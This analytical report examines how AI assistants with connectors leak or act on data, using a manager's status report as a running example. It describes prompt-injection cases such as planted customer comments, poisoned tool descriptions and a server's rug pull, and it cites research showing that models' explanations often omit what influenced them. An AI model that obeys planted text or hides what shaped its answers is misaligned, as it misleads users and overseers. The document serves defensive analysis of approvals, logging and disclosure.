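Labels don't show whether a sentence is true. The quarantined model reads the customer's comment when it writes the status report, so planted text could make it describe issue 412 as nearly fixed. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the assistant produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could ban untrusted text from messages, but then a report on customers' problems couldn't use anything the customers wrote. CapLite's guarantee also doesn't cover the text of messages or the final answer.

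False information can also affect what the assistant does. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Their planner writes a program in advance with many branches, such as one for pages with a cookie notice and one for pages without. An attacker can't add a branch, but can fake a notice to make the program take the wrong branch. If the manager's program emailed the director whenever an issue was critical, a customer could trigger that email by exaggerating a problem.

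Someone may have permission to read something and still be the wrong person to send it to. FIDES can label an email with its permitted readers, based on its sender and recipients, but the label doesn't show what each reader should learn in a new situation. If a note about dismissing an employee is in a folder that the whole company can open, the labels let the assistant send the note to that employee. OpenAI's constraint on email addresses would also allow this, since the employee has a company address.

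An assistant's actions can also reveal private information, even if it sends no private text. If it queries a search service only when a customer has complained, the search company can infer the complaint from the query. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, because a rule strict enough to do so would block most useful work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an attacker may also learn private data from a blocked request if they can see its contents, but that seeing only which tool the system blocked is harmless.

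The guarantees also depend on some of the text being trustworthy. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, as do Xu and colleagues. This is reasonable for a company that writes all its own tools. But the maker of the manager's small search service wrote its description, and the planning model reads that description before making a plan. A poisoned description could therefore influence the part of the system that these designs protect most. Policies on outgoing data would still apply, as long as the host, not the connector's maker, sets the labels.

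Finally, somebody has to write and update the policies. For the status report, that means deciding whether error codes may go to the search service and whether the director may read a summary of the recovery plan. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for relaxing labels as an unsolved problem. Without such rules, the system has to refuse the call or ask the user, and Willison worries that people who get too many approval requests will approve everything.

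## What users are shown and asked to approve

Several of these designs leave difficult cases for the user to decide. This helps only if the user reads the question and it contains enough information to judge the request.

### Connecting a service and choosing it for a chat

When the manager connects the tracker to ChatGPT, the tracker's consent screen shows the full list of scopes, according to OpenAI's whitepaper. The manager also sees the app's terms and privacy policy before enabling it. Some apps need no sign-in, so they have no consent screen. If the small search service is one of them, the manager gets less information about it than about the other services, even though it is run by the company they know least.

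Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* separates the decision to connect a service from the decision to let the assistant use the connection. It also says that a connector needs full access to the service, which is too strong because many services offer narrower scopes. But it is right that people are tempted to tick a box that always allows access so they never have to think about it again.

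In a ChatGPT conversation, the manager can name an app with an @ sign or pick it from the "+" menu. Claude has a switch for each connector and a setting for whether connectors load at the start or only when needed. Anthropic recommends loading them at the start for people with fewer than ten connectors in constant use, although this takes up more space in the conversation.

### ChatGPT's permission levels

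After a user connects a service, a permission level determines when ChatGPT stops to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels. The table shows how each one applies to the status report.

| Permission level | Searching the tracker, drive or search service | Closing an issue or emailing the report |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks |
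| Allow low-risk actions | Usually doesn't ask | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Usually doesn't ask |

The "Allow low-risk actions" setting applies unless another setting or policy overrides it. OpenAI doesn't define a low-risk action, but it says some actions may need more review, such as sending a message, editing or deleting a file, changing who has access, buying something and sharing sensitive personal information.

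At every level except "Always ask", a search query containing a customer's name could go to the search company without the manager seeing it first. This is because the levels mostly distinguish reading data from changing it, and a search counts as reading even when it discloses information.

The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer "Allow all actions", though an individual app or account may. Users can also relax the approval settings from within a prompt. One button approves the current action and all future low-risk actions on the same account. On some personal accounts, an "Always allow" button stops repeated prompts for that connection's supported actions. A manager hurrying to finish one report could therefore change which actions ChatGPT asks them to approve for months afterward.

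Financial transactions have the strictest rule. OpenAI requires users to confirm each trade separately in a process that the financial provider controls, and a saved permission can't replace this confirmation. OpenAI also tells users to check the provider's receipt, because a message from ChatGPT doesn't prove that the trade went through.

### Whether changes always need confirmation

OpenAI's June 2026 whitepaper states that ChatGPT "requires user confirmation before execution" of external write actions, which seems to contradict the two looser levels. But two pages later it says that Enterprise administrators can choose when ChatGPT asks. Their options closely match the four levels, and the loosest allows broad use of apps, subject to OpenAI's safety protections.

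The two documents can be reconciled if changes require confirmation by default and administrators, or users with personal accounts, can relax that rule. The whitepaper's first statement would then be too broad. The help page is newer, so it is the better guide to what ChatGPT does now.

OpenAI's documents are less clear about custom connectors. According to the whitepaper, ChatGPT is designed to always require explicit confirmation for changes made through them. This rule isn't on the help page. According to that page, "Always allow" isn't available for actions that need additional safety review. Those actions may include changes through custom connectors, but OpenAI doesn't say so. If the small search service added a tool that makes changes, the manager couldn't be sure from these documents that ChatGPT would ask before every use.

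### What an approval prompt shows

ChatGPT's approval card describes the app and the proposed action, and OpenAI tells users to review both, along with the account. The help page does not describe a way to view the full arguments sent to the app or the text it returns. A description can omit important details, as when Cursor's dialog described an action that stole a login key as adding numbers.

Even a complete approval prompt can't show the service's reply, because the user approves the call before the service answers. If the manager approves a search of open issues, the planted comment under issue 398 arrives after that approval. The manager gets another chance to stop the attack only if the model's next step also needs approval.

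Programming tools often show more. The design comparison in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes Claude Code, which shows a file edit as a line-by-line comparison of old and new text. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, has a restricted mode that asks before every action. The programming agent Devin asks the user to approve a plan first and the finished code later. These displays work well for code because a change has a clear before and after. A search query has no earlier version to compare it with, so the user has to know what its words reveal and to whom.

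Some risky actions bring up no prompt at all, as when Copilot Cowork posted the Teams message that leaked the user's files.

The Model Context Protocol specification lets a connector's server respond to a tool call by asking for more information, for example with a form requesting the user's GitHub username. The connector's maker writes the message on the form, so the user has to judge whether that company needs the answer.

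Actions that start in a connector's widget, such as button clicks, follow the same consent path as any other tool call, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post about the July release. If the user's settings let a tool run without a prompt, clicking a button that calls the tool also runs it without a prompt.

### Manual, Auto and Skip in Claude

Claude has three modes. In Manual, it asks the user to approve actions. In Auto, a software check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In Skip, Claude neither asks for approval nor runs that check, and Anthropic recommends it only for people who completely trust every connector, file and app involved. In the browser extension, users can approve a single action or always allow actions on a website, though some sites require approval every time.

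These modes began in tools for longer jobs but now also affect people who only want to chat. Anthropic combined Claude's chat with Cowork, its office agent, for Pro and Max subscribers in September 2026 and for Enterprise customers the next month, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would start new sessions in Auto by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

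An organisation may be able to make Claude ask before using connector tools that can make changes, even if a user has chosen "Always allow". *Modes and Governance*, an unofficial training page, describes a setting for this. It also describes a prompt that appears in all three modes before Cowork permanently deletes files.

On personal plans, ChatGPT and Claude now take most actions by default without asking the user. Each company's software determines which actions are risky enough to stop.

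### What the MCP specification requires

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Hosts should also make clear which tools the model has, show when it uses one and ask the user to confirm operations. Before each call, they should show the user the arguments to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. They should also keep a log.

Each of these recommendations uses the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards means that a developer may do otherwise for a good reason, whereas "MUST" marks an absolute requirement. The page on tools contains no recommendation to show users the text that a tool returns.

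The overview page of the Model Context Protocol specification is worded more strictly: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and according to the same page, such words have their formal meaning only in capitals and the protocol can't enforce its principles of consent.

A host can therefore run tools without asking each time and still follow the standard. Its developer could argue that a user who selects "Allow all actions" has consented in advance. This argument is weaker for connectors that change, because the overview page also says users should understand what each tool does before authorising it, and they can't have understood a tool that the maker added after they consented.

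### Whether people catch dangerous actions

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of human reviewers that Anthropic conducted before it changed the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

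143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to remove most of the prompts. In a post with the same title, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checks are better than constant questions, but points out that they still missed 11% of the commands.

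People did much better in a browser game by ScaleX, in which players approve or deny an AI agent's commands. A marketing newsletter, The AI Marketing Collective's *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday* (2026), reports that the average player missed about one threat in three across 409,000 decisions. Players also blocked a harmless command that deletes a folder called `dist` 45% of the time. Because they chose to play and worked against the clock, the game is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it suggests that people who expect threats catch more of them and raise more false alarms.

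*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested people who had no reason to expect an attack. The 303 participants did realistic tasks with an AI agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, they chose a job candidate when one résumé contained a hidden note. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the deception, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent because people took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to check.

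### Whether more detail helps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of approval prompt. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text makes the agent copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows the problem.

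The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each kind of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
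| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when they were shown more information, but even with the best prompt they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The volunteers, who came from social media, knew that their job was to review requests, so busy users might do worse.

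The full log also took more than twice as long to review as the short description. At these speeds, someone who answered 50 prompts a day would spend about 14 minutes reading short descriptions or 32 minutes reading full logs.

### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts tend to approve them out of habit or turn them off, which researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The drop from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's test sessions is better evidence of carelessness, because all the commands counted were dangerous.

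Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

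Users may pay more attention when asked to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

### What administrators and private users can check afterwards

Enterprise and Edu administrators can export logs that show the user, the time, the app and the full input for each request. In OpenAI's example, the input is the search query "List recent architecture decisions". The matching response event gives the titles and links of two documents but not their text.

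If the model sent a customer's name to the search service, an administrator could find the name in the log. The comment that caused the model to send it might be harder to find. If the tracker's response event looked like OpenAI's example, it would identify issue 398 but not include the planted text. The administrator would have to open the issue in the tracker, where someone might have edited the text since. Other apps may log more of what they return.

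OpenAI aims to put 99% of events into a log file within 30 minutes, so the log is more useful for investigating incidents than for preventing them. Background calls may lack a conversation identifier, which makes tasks that run without a user harder to trace. The log also lets an employer read what employees' assistants searched for, which improves company oversight but reduces employees' privacy.

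OpenAI doesn't offer this export for personal accounts. Users with these accounts can reread the conversation, follow any sources ChatGPT cites, and look for changes in the connected services. In the attack on Atlassian's Rovo, a user who reopened the conversation found no trace of the leak.

### Who should do the monitoring

Privacy International objects that AI companies leave users to watch for attacks the companies can't prevent. It quotes Anthropic's warning, which recommends that users monitor Claude and stop it if it accesses data unexpectedly, and a similar one from OpenAI. The charity finds this hard to reconcile with the promise of a tool that saves people work. It wants the industry to settle who bears the risk before promoting assistants for their ability to change things in other services.

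The usual objection to asking about everything is that it makes an assistant too tiresome to use. With "Always ask", the manager would have to approve searches of the tracker, the drive and the search service before getting a routine report. Anthropic writes that prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. It also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the keenest users may have adopted it first.

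Privacy International doesn't ask for more prompts, and blames cookie banners for teaching people to click through them, so it and Anthropic disagree mainly about responsibility. Anthropic's experiment supports the charity's claim that users make poor monitors. Auto mode moves much of the daily monitoring to the provider, but doesn't settle who bears the loss when the provider's check fails. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

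Users are unlikely to catch much of what auto mode misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers had refused only six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The published comparison covers only Claude Code, but the new default also applies to apps where the danger may be an email sent to the wrong person.

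Some decisions still need the user because they depend on things the provider can't know. The software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged the same permission differently depending on the task, its scope and where the agent was working. For example, software can check whether a status report contains a password, but a manager may be the only person who knows that the director shouldn't see the recovery plan yet.

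## What disclosure of connections would have to contain

To decide whether the director should see the recovery plan, the manager has to know that the report draws on it. The manager would also want to know whether a customer's name had gone to the search company, and whether that company had rewritten its tool description since the manager approved the connection. Existing laws and platform rules require companies to disclose some of this, but the company that must disclose it often doesn't have the information.

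### The right to know who received personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the organisation or person that decides why and how to use personal data. When a controller collects data from somebody, Article 13 requires it to tell that person at the time who will receive the data. Article 14 covers data from other sources and normally allows up to a month. Both articles let the controller give only the categories of recipients instead of naming them, so a privacy notice can just say "IT service providers".

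Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to ask who has received their personal data. The leading ruling on what they can find out is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023). A man asked the Austrian postal company who had received his data, and the company replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing. During the lawsuit it said these partners included mail-order advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties, but it did not name any of them.

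The Court ruled that a controller must identify the actual recipients. The controller may give only categories of recipients if it can't identify them, for example because they aren't known yet, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Court reasoned that people need the names to use their other rights, such as the right to have data corrected or deleted.

Suppose the assistant put the name of the person who reported issue 398 into a search query, and that person later asks the manager's employer who received their data. The employer would have to name the search company. On an Enterprise plan, the employer could find the query in ChatGPT's logs, but if the request came after OpenAI's 30-day limit, it would need its own copy. The Court did not discuss controllers that knew the recipient and then deleted the record.

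Article 15 also entitles people to any available information about where a controller got their data, if it didn't come from them. This is the closest these articles come to requiring a provenance record.

The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, which leaves large gaps in what must be disclosed. It usually doesn't cover a query that reveals the name of a bank, or a paragraph of the recovery plan about server capacity. Articles 13 to 15 also don't require anyone to tell the manager which tool descriptions the model read.

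The right of access also depends on people suspecting there is something to ask about. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, uses the term "invisible processing" for the use of personal data without people's knowledge. It warns that AI agents make this a particular concern because information may pass between several agents and organisations. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the report dates from January 2026 and isn't formal guidance.

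### Who owes the notice

The status report can involve an assistant from OpenAI, a connector from the search company and an AI service that company uses. Under the GDPR, each company's duties depend on its role. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions, and the controller remains responsible for informing people.

The manager's employer decides to use the assistant for work, so it is probably the controller for the customer's data and must give the customer the notice. OpenAI would usually be the employer's processor on a business plan and a controller on a personal one. The search company would be a processor if it had agreed to handle queries only on the employer's instructions. If the manager only added the search company's web address, the company is more likely a controller that must give its own notice. The AI service that the search company uses would normally be the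 search company's processor.

These roles depend on contracts and on what each company does in practice. The ICO lists determining them as one of the new data protection risks of AI agents.

The employer owes the customer an answer but can't see what the search company does with a query. The search company knows which AI service it uses, but may not know whose data the query contains or how to reach that person. So a notice from any one of these companies would be incomplete.

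The companies could solve this if each one reported where it sent the data. The host would record what it sent to each connector, each connector's maker would name the companies it passed data to, and the controller would combine these records. No rule described here requires disclosure of the whole chain, but each company would only have to report what it knows.

The ICO argues that members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to maintain controls on agents without help, and that suppliers should have good controls in place before they sell a system.

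### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the current dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
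| Requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act is about whether people know that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output, so a provider can comply without listing its connectors. A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

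The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go a little further for agents. An agent that deals with other people should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the manager's assistant emailed the director by itself, the email would have to state both facts, but this duty wouldn't apply if the manager reviewed the report and sent it personally.

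The guidelines also say that agents should disclose themselves to the person instructing them at key steps, including when they rely on the output of other AI systems. Read literally, this means the agent should repeat that it is an AI, but it doesn't clearly require the agent to name the other system.

Background calls between AI systems are exempt if their output isn't meant to reach a person. AI search tools that only retrieve information, without generating or changing it, are also exempt. That would probably cover the small search service if it only returned articles. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

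### Directory rules and the NSA's advice

OpenAI requires every plugin submitted to its directory to have a published privacy policy. The policy must state what kinds of personal data the developer collects and why, what categories of recipients get the data, how long the developer keeps it and what controls users have. VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT also tells users what types of data an app may receive before they connect it. Anthropic notes that each connector has its own privacy policy and advises users to read it before connecting.

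These policies describe what could happen to a user's data, and they only need to list categories of recipients. A manager who read all of them still wouldn't know whether a customer's name had been sent anywhere for Monday's report. The directory rules also don't cover the search service, and the audits of OpenAI's earlier GPT Actions suggest that compliance may be poor.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) comes closer to calling for a record of what actually happened. It warns that a server, once approved, can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval, and that users often don't know. It also found that many MCP implementations log little or nothing.

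The NSA recommends that organisations log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, along with a hash of each result where feasible. It also recommends keeping an inventory of MCP agents and tools, including their versions and known security problems. Some of its advice about sessions is out of date because the July 2026 release of MCP removed sessions.

The NSA guidance is for organisations, and most of it is about helping security staff investigate incidents. An organisation could follow all of it without showing its employees anything. But users would need to see most of what the NSA wants logged, so a company with good logs already records much of the information it would have to show them.

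### Six things to disclose

A complete disclosure would have to cover six things. The table shows who has the information and when a user needs it.

| Information | Who has it | Can they record it reliably? | When the user needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active connections | The host | Yes | Before making a request |
| Text each connector adds to the context | The host | Yes, word for word | When connecting, and when the text changes |
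| What went to whom | The host, then each connector's maker | Yes for the host's own calls. Later transfers depend on what the makers report | Before an unusual disclosure, otherwise with the answer |
| Which sources shaped the answer | Nobody directly | Only as an estimate | With the answer |
| What somebody stored | Every company that received a copy | Each company can record only its own copies | When the assistant saves a memory, and when the user disconnects |
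| Changes since approval | The host, if it kept the approved version | Yes for text and permissions, no for the maker's program | Before the next use |

The list of active connections has to include ones the model never called, because a poisoned tool description can steer an assistant even if the tool never runs. It should also include web search and memory, which users may not think of as connections.

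Few people would read the descriptions of 30 or 40 tools. The full text should still be available, because a security team or a curious user could check it for everyone else. Most users would get more from a notice of what has changed, such as "This tool now asks for a customer's name."

To show what the assistant sent, the host would have to show the full query, because a summary such as "searched for error E-1107" could omit that the query also named the customer. The host would also have to list the details it attached automatically, such as an approximate location and a user identifier.

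A record of stored data should separate copies that the user can delete from copies that only another company can delete. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that deletes personal data at someone's request normally has to tell each recipient of that data. The controller can't do this if nobody recorded who the recipients were.

A change record would also expose rug pulls, in which a server replaces harmless instructions with malicious ones. The NSA describes a case where a server did this after its second use and made an assistant reveal a user's WhatsApp messages.

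### Recording the exact text

The host puts the context together, so it can record exactly what the model received. It has to record this when the model receives it, because repeating the search later may return different documents.

In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 queries on a collection of 1,060 synthetic documents. They repeated each query using a common type of search that matches by meaning and takes a shortcut to save time. For 80% of the queries, the documents returned varied between repeats. On average, about 61% of the documents found by either of two identical searches appeared in both. An investigator who repeated the manager's search a month later could therefore miss the article that had misled the assistant.

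ContextNest is a system for keeping such records. It stores every version of a document with its author, the time and a hash that also covers the previous version, so nobody can change the history without being detected. It also logs which version an agent reads, so an auditor can check whether the agent relied on a current policy or one the company had already replaced.

Sulpovar and colleagues also tested whether their system keeps outdated documents out of answers. Its answers passed 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for keyword search. With only 30 queries, the difference amounts to one or two answers and could easily be due to chance. Sulpovar works for PromptOwl, a company in this field. The argument for recording versions doesn't depend on this result, because nobody can tell from a log without versions which text the model read.

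If the customer edits the planted comment under issue 398 after the assistant has read it, an investigator who has only a hash of the earlier version can prove that the text changed but can't recover what it said. The host or the tracker has to store the text itself to keep that evidence.

### What was present and what had influence

A log of the context shows that the model received an article, but not whether the article affected the report. Sulpovar and colleagues write about reconstructing which versions "informed an agent output", but their system records which versions the agent read.

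Saying that a source influenced a report means that the report would have been different without it. As in the comparison with a connector on and off, the host can test this by having the model write the report several times with and without each source. With eight sources, the assistant would have to write the report 90 times to complete ten runs without each source and ten with all of them.

Even then, the test can miss a source's influence. Suppose two articles both say that an expired certificate causes error E-1107. If the host removes either one, the report doesn't change because the model still has the same explanation from the other, so the test would suggest that neither article mattered. The host could detect this by removing sources in combination, but eight sources give 256 possible combinations.

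Some influences also act before the model writes its answer. For example, a tool description might lead the model to choose the small search service over web search. To test whether it did, the host would have to repeat the whole task, including new calls to outside companies. A provider could do that in an investigation, but it would hardly be practical for every request.

A routine disclosure should state as fact only what the host recorded, such as "The assistant read this article before writing the report." It should label any statement about influence as an estimate and explain how the host made that estimate.

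### Citations and models' explanations

Citations may not show which documents a model used, though they seem a simpler form of disclosure because the model names its own sources. A citation is correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful if the model relied on the document, so it can be correct without being faithful. For example, a model might state the cause of E-1107 from its training and then cite an article that agrees.

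In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) found that up to 57% of citations weren't faithful, meaning the model hadn't relied on the cited source for the claim. Such citations can still help a reader check a fact, but they are poor evidence of where the model got it.

Citations also leave out some kinds of influence. Assistants cite articles and files but don't normally cite a tool description or a connector's server instructions. If the search company's tool description praised a product and the model then recommended it, the report might cite only an article that mentions the product.

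Models' own explanations have similar problems. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

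Both models are old, and answering a multiple-choice question is very different from writing a status report. But the experiment is useful because the researchers knew the hint had made a difference, which users almost never know.

If a model mentions a source, the user has something to check, but if it doesn't, the user learns very little. Suppose a source has a 50% chance of having influenced an answer, and the model mentions real influences 25% of the time and never invents one. If the model doesn't mention the source, the chance that it influenced the answer falls only to about 43%.

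A model under attack is even less reliable, because the attack may also shape the explanation it gives the user. In the public competition, for example, attackers had to hide their success from the user.

### What models should say about planted instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to treat instructions in tool outputs and attached files as information by default. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) similarly says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them.

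These rules tell a model not to obey planted text, but they don't specify whether it should mention the text to the user. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for agents that operate a computer describes one approach. A separate filter checks screenshots for planted instructions and, if it finds any, steers the model to ask the user for confirmation before the next action.

If the assistant tells the manager about the instructions in the comment, the manager could warn colleagues, remove the comment from the tracker and ask the customer about it. But a model can report only the instructions it detects, and the ones it misses are more likely to work. A message that the assistant found nothing suspicious could therefore reassure people when the assistant has missed harmful instructions.

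The notice should report what the filter found and list the actions the assistant took afterwards. The host can record both without relying on the model to report them. If the notice quotes the planted text, it should use plain text with no working links or images, since these could leak data.

If the host also marked harmless requests as attacks, such as a customer's request to escalate an issue, people would soon ignore the warning.

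### Whether people read notices

The most obvious objection to these disclosures is that nobody will read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed terms that included giving up their first-born child as payment.

Layered notices, which give a short summary with a link to the full text, are a common remedy. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) compared them with other formats among 749 internet users. People found answers faster with layered notices than with ordinary policies, but their answers were less accurate. If the answer isn't in the summary, readers may assume they have seen everything.

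Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010), in *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, tested a privacy notice laid out as a table, modelled on the nutrition labels on food. Their 764 participants found information faster and more accurately in standardised formats than in full policies or layered notices. But the participants had a reason to look, since they had to answer the researchers' questions. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, found that simpler notices and warning labels had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to reveal.

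All four studies concern policies that describe what a company might do. Users might pay more attention to a record of what just happened to their own data, but none of these studies tested that. The earlier experiments with approval prompts and warnings give the idea some support, since people caught more problems when the message explained an action's consequence or interrupted the task.

A host could avoid asking the user about every search by interrupting only for unusual disclosures, such as the first query that sends a customer's name to a particular recipient. It would record routine searches without prompting the user. The host would need a way to recognise names, which will sometimes fail.

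A disclosure can be useful even if most people never open it. Administrators, journalists and regulators can read the records and spot a connector that collects too much. Software can help too, and the ICO lists "privacy management agents" among the opportunities of agentic AI. Such an agent would have to treat the records as untrusted content, since they can include planted text.

### The record as a privacy risk

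A full record would contain the confidential passages the assistant read, the customer's comment and every query. It would be valuable to a thief, and it would let employers see more of what their staff do. It could also keep data that the user had deleted everywhere else.

The host can reduce this risk by storing a link and a hash instead of the full text. The drive's permissions would then still control who can open the recovery plan. But hashes don't hide short or predictable text. For example, anyone could hash each of the 10,000 possible error codes and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

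Links and hashes aren't enough if somebody edits or deletes the source. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for a few weeks, to allow time to investigate incidents, and then keep only links and hashes. The list of recipients should be kept longer, because people can ask who received their data long after the task. The periods would depend on the organisation, but the GDPR doesn't allow it to keep personal data longer than it needs.

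The host should also show each person only what they are allowed to see in the original service. If the manager shares the report with the director, the attached record must not reveal any part of the recovery plan that the director can't access.

### Whether detail helps attackers

An attacker who knows what a filter catches can reword a planted comment until it passes. The victim's record helps the attacker do this only if the attacker can read it. But attackers can also test planted text on their own accounts, where they could see what the record flags.

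A record would make these tests faster and more precise, particularly if it included the filter's score or the rule the text triggered. Users don't need those details, so a host could tell them only that it had flagged a comment and give the reason to its security staff.

Disclosing most other items in the record would reveal little confidential information. A connector's maker already knows its tool descriptions, and anyone who connects to a server can usually request its list of tools. The names of recipients may be commercially sensitive, but the GDPR's introductory text says that concern for trade secrets shouldn't lead a company to refuse people all information.

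### A disclosure record for the status report

The following example shows what ChatGPT could give the manager with the report. The dates and details are invented. The short view puts the most unexpected facts first and leaves out routine searches:

```
STATUS REPORT, 4 December 2026, 10:42

Sent outside your company
  The name "Harlow Bank" and error code E-1107, to the search service.

Changed since you approved it
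  The search service rewrote its tool description on 2 December.
  It now asks for the customer's name.

A customer's comment on issue 398 contains instructions for AI assistants. After reading it, the assistant made two searches and changed nothing in your connected services.

Also used: issue tracker, cloud drive, web search.
Saved to memory: nothing.

[Full record]  [Turn off the search service]
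```

The short view lists the new description and the customer's name separately, without stating that one caused the other. The manager can see that they might be connected and decide whether to keep using the service. The view also doesn't state that the assistant ignored the planted comment. The comment might have changed the report's wording, so the manager should compare the report's account of issue 398 with the issue itself.

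The user sees this notice only after the search company has received the bank's name. A host that interrupted the user for unusual disclosures would have shown the first two items before sending the query.

The full view gives the evidence for each item and shows how far the manager can rely on it:

| Item | Record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active connections | Issue tracker (read and write), cloud drive (read only), search service (read only), web search, memory | Recorded by the host |
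| Text from connectors' makers | Descriptions of 12 tracker tools, 9 drive tools and 2 search tools, and the tracker's server instructions, with links to the full text | Recorded by the host |
| Content read | Issues 412 and 398, two comments, two passages from the recovery plan (version of 1 December), three articles, five web results | Recorded by the host, with a hash of each text |
| Authors | One comment from a colleague, one from a customer. Recovery plan last edited by a colleague. Articles and web results from outside the company | Reported by each service, not checked by the host |
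| Sent to the tracker | Project "Website", status "open" | Recorded by the host |
| Sent to the drive | "Recovery plan export large files" | Recorded by the host |
| Sent to the search service | "E-1107 login failure Harlow Bank after March migration" | Recorded by the host |
| Sent to web search | "E-1107 login error" | Recorded by the host |
| Details attached to the three connector calls | Approximate location, identifiers for the user and the conversation | Recorded by the host |
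| Passed on by the search service | "AI service providers", with no names given | The maker's privacy policy, not checked |
| Flagged text | Customer's comment on issue 398, shown as plain text | Found by a filter, which can miss instructions or raise false alarms |
| Actions after the flagged text | One query to the search service, one web search, no changes to files or issues | Recorded by the host |
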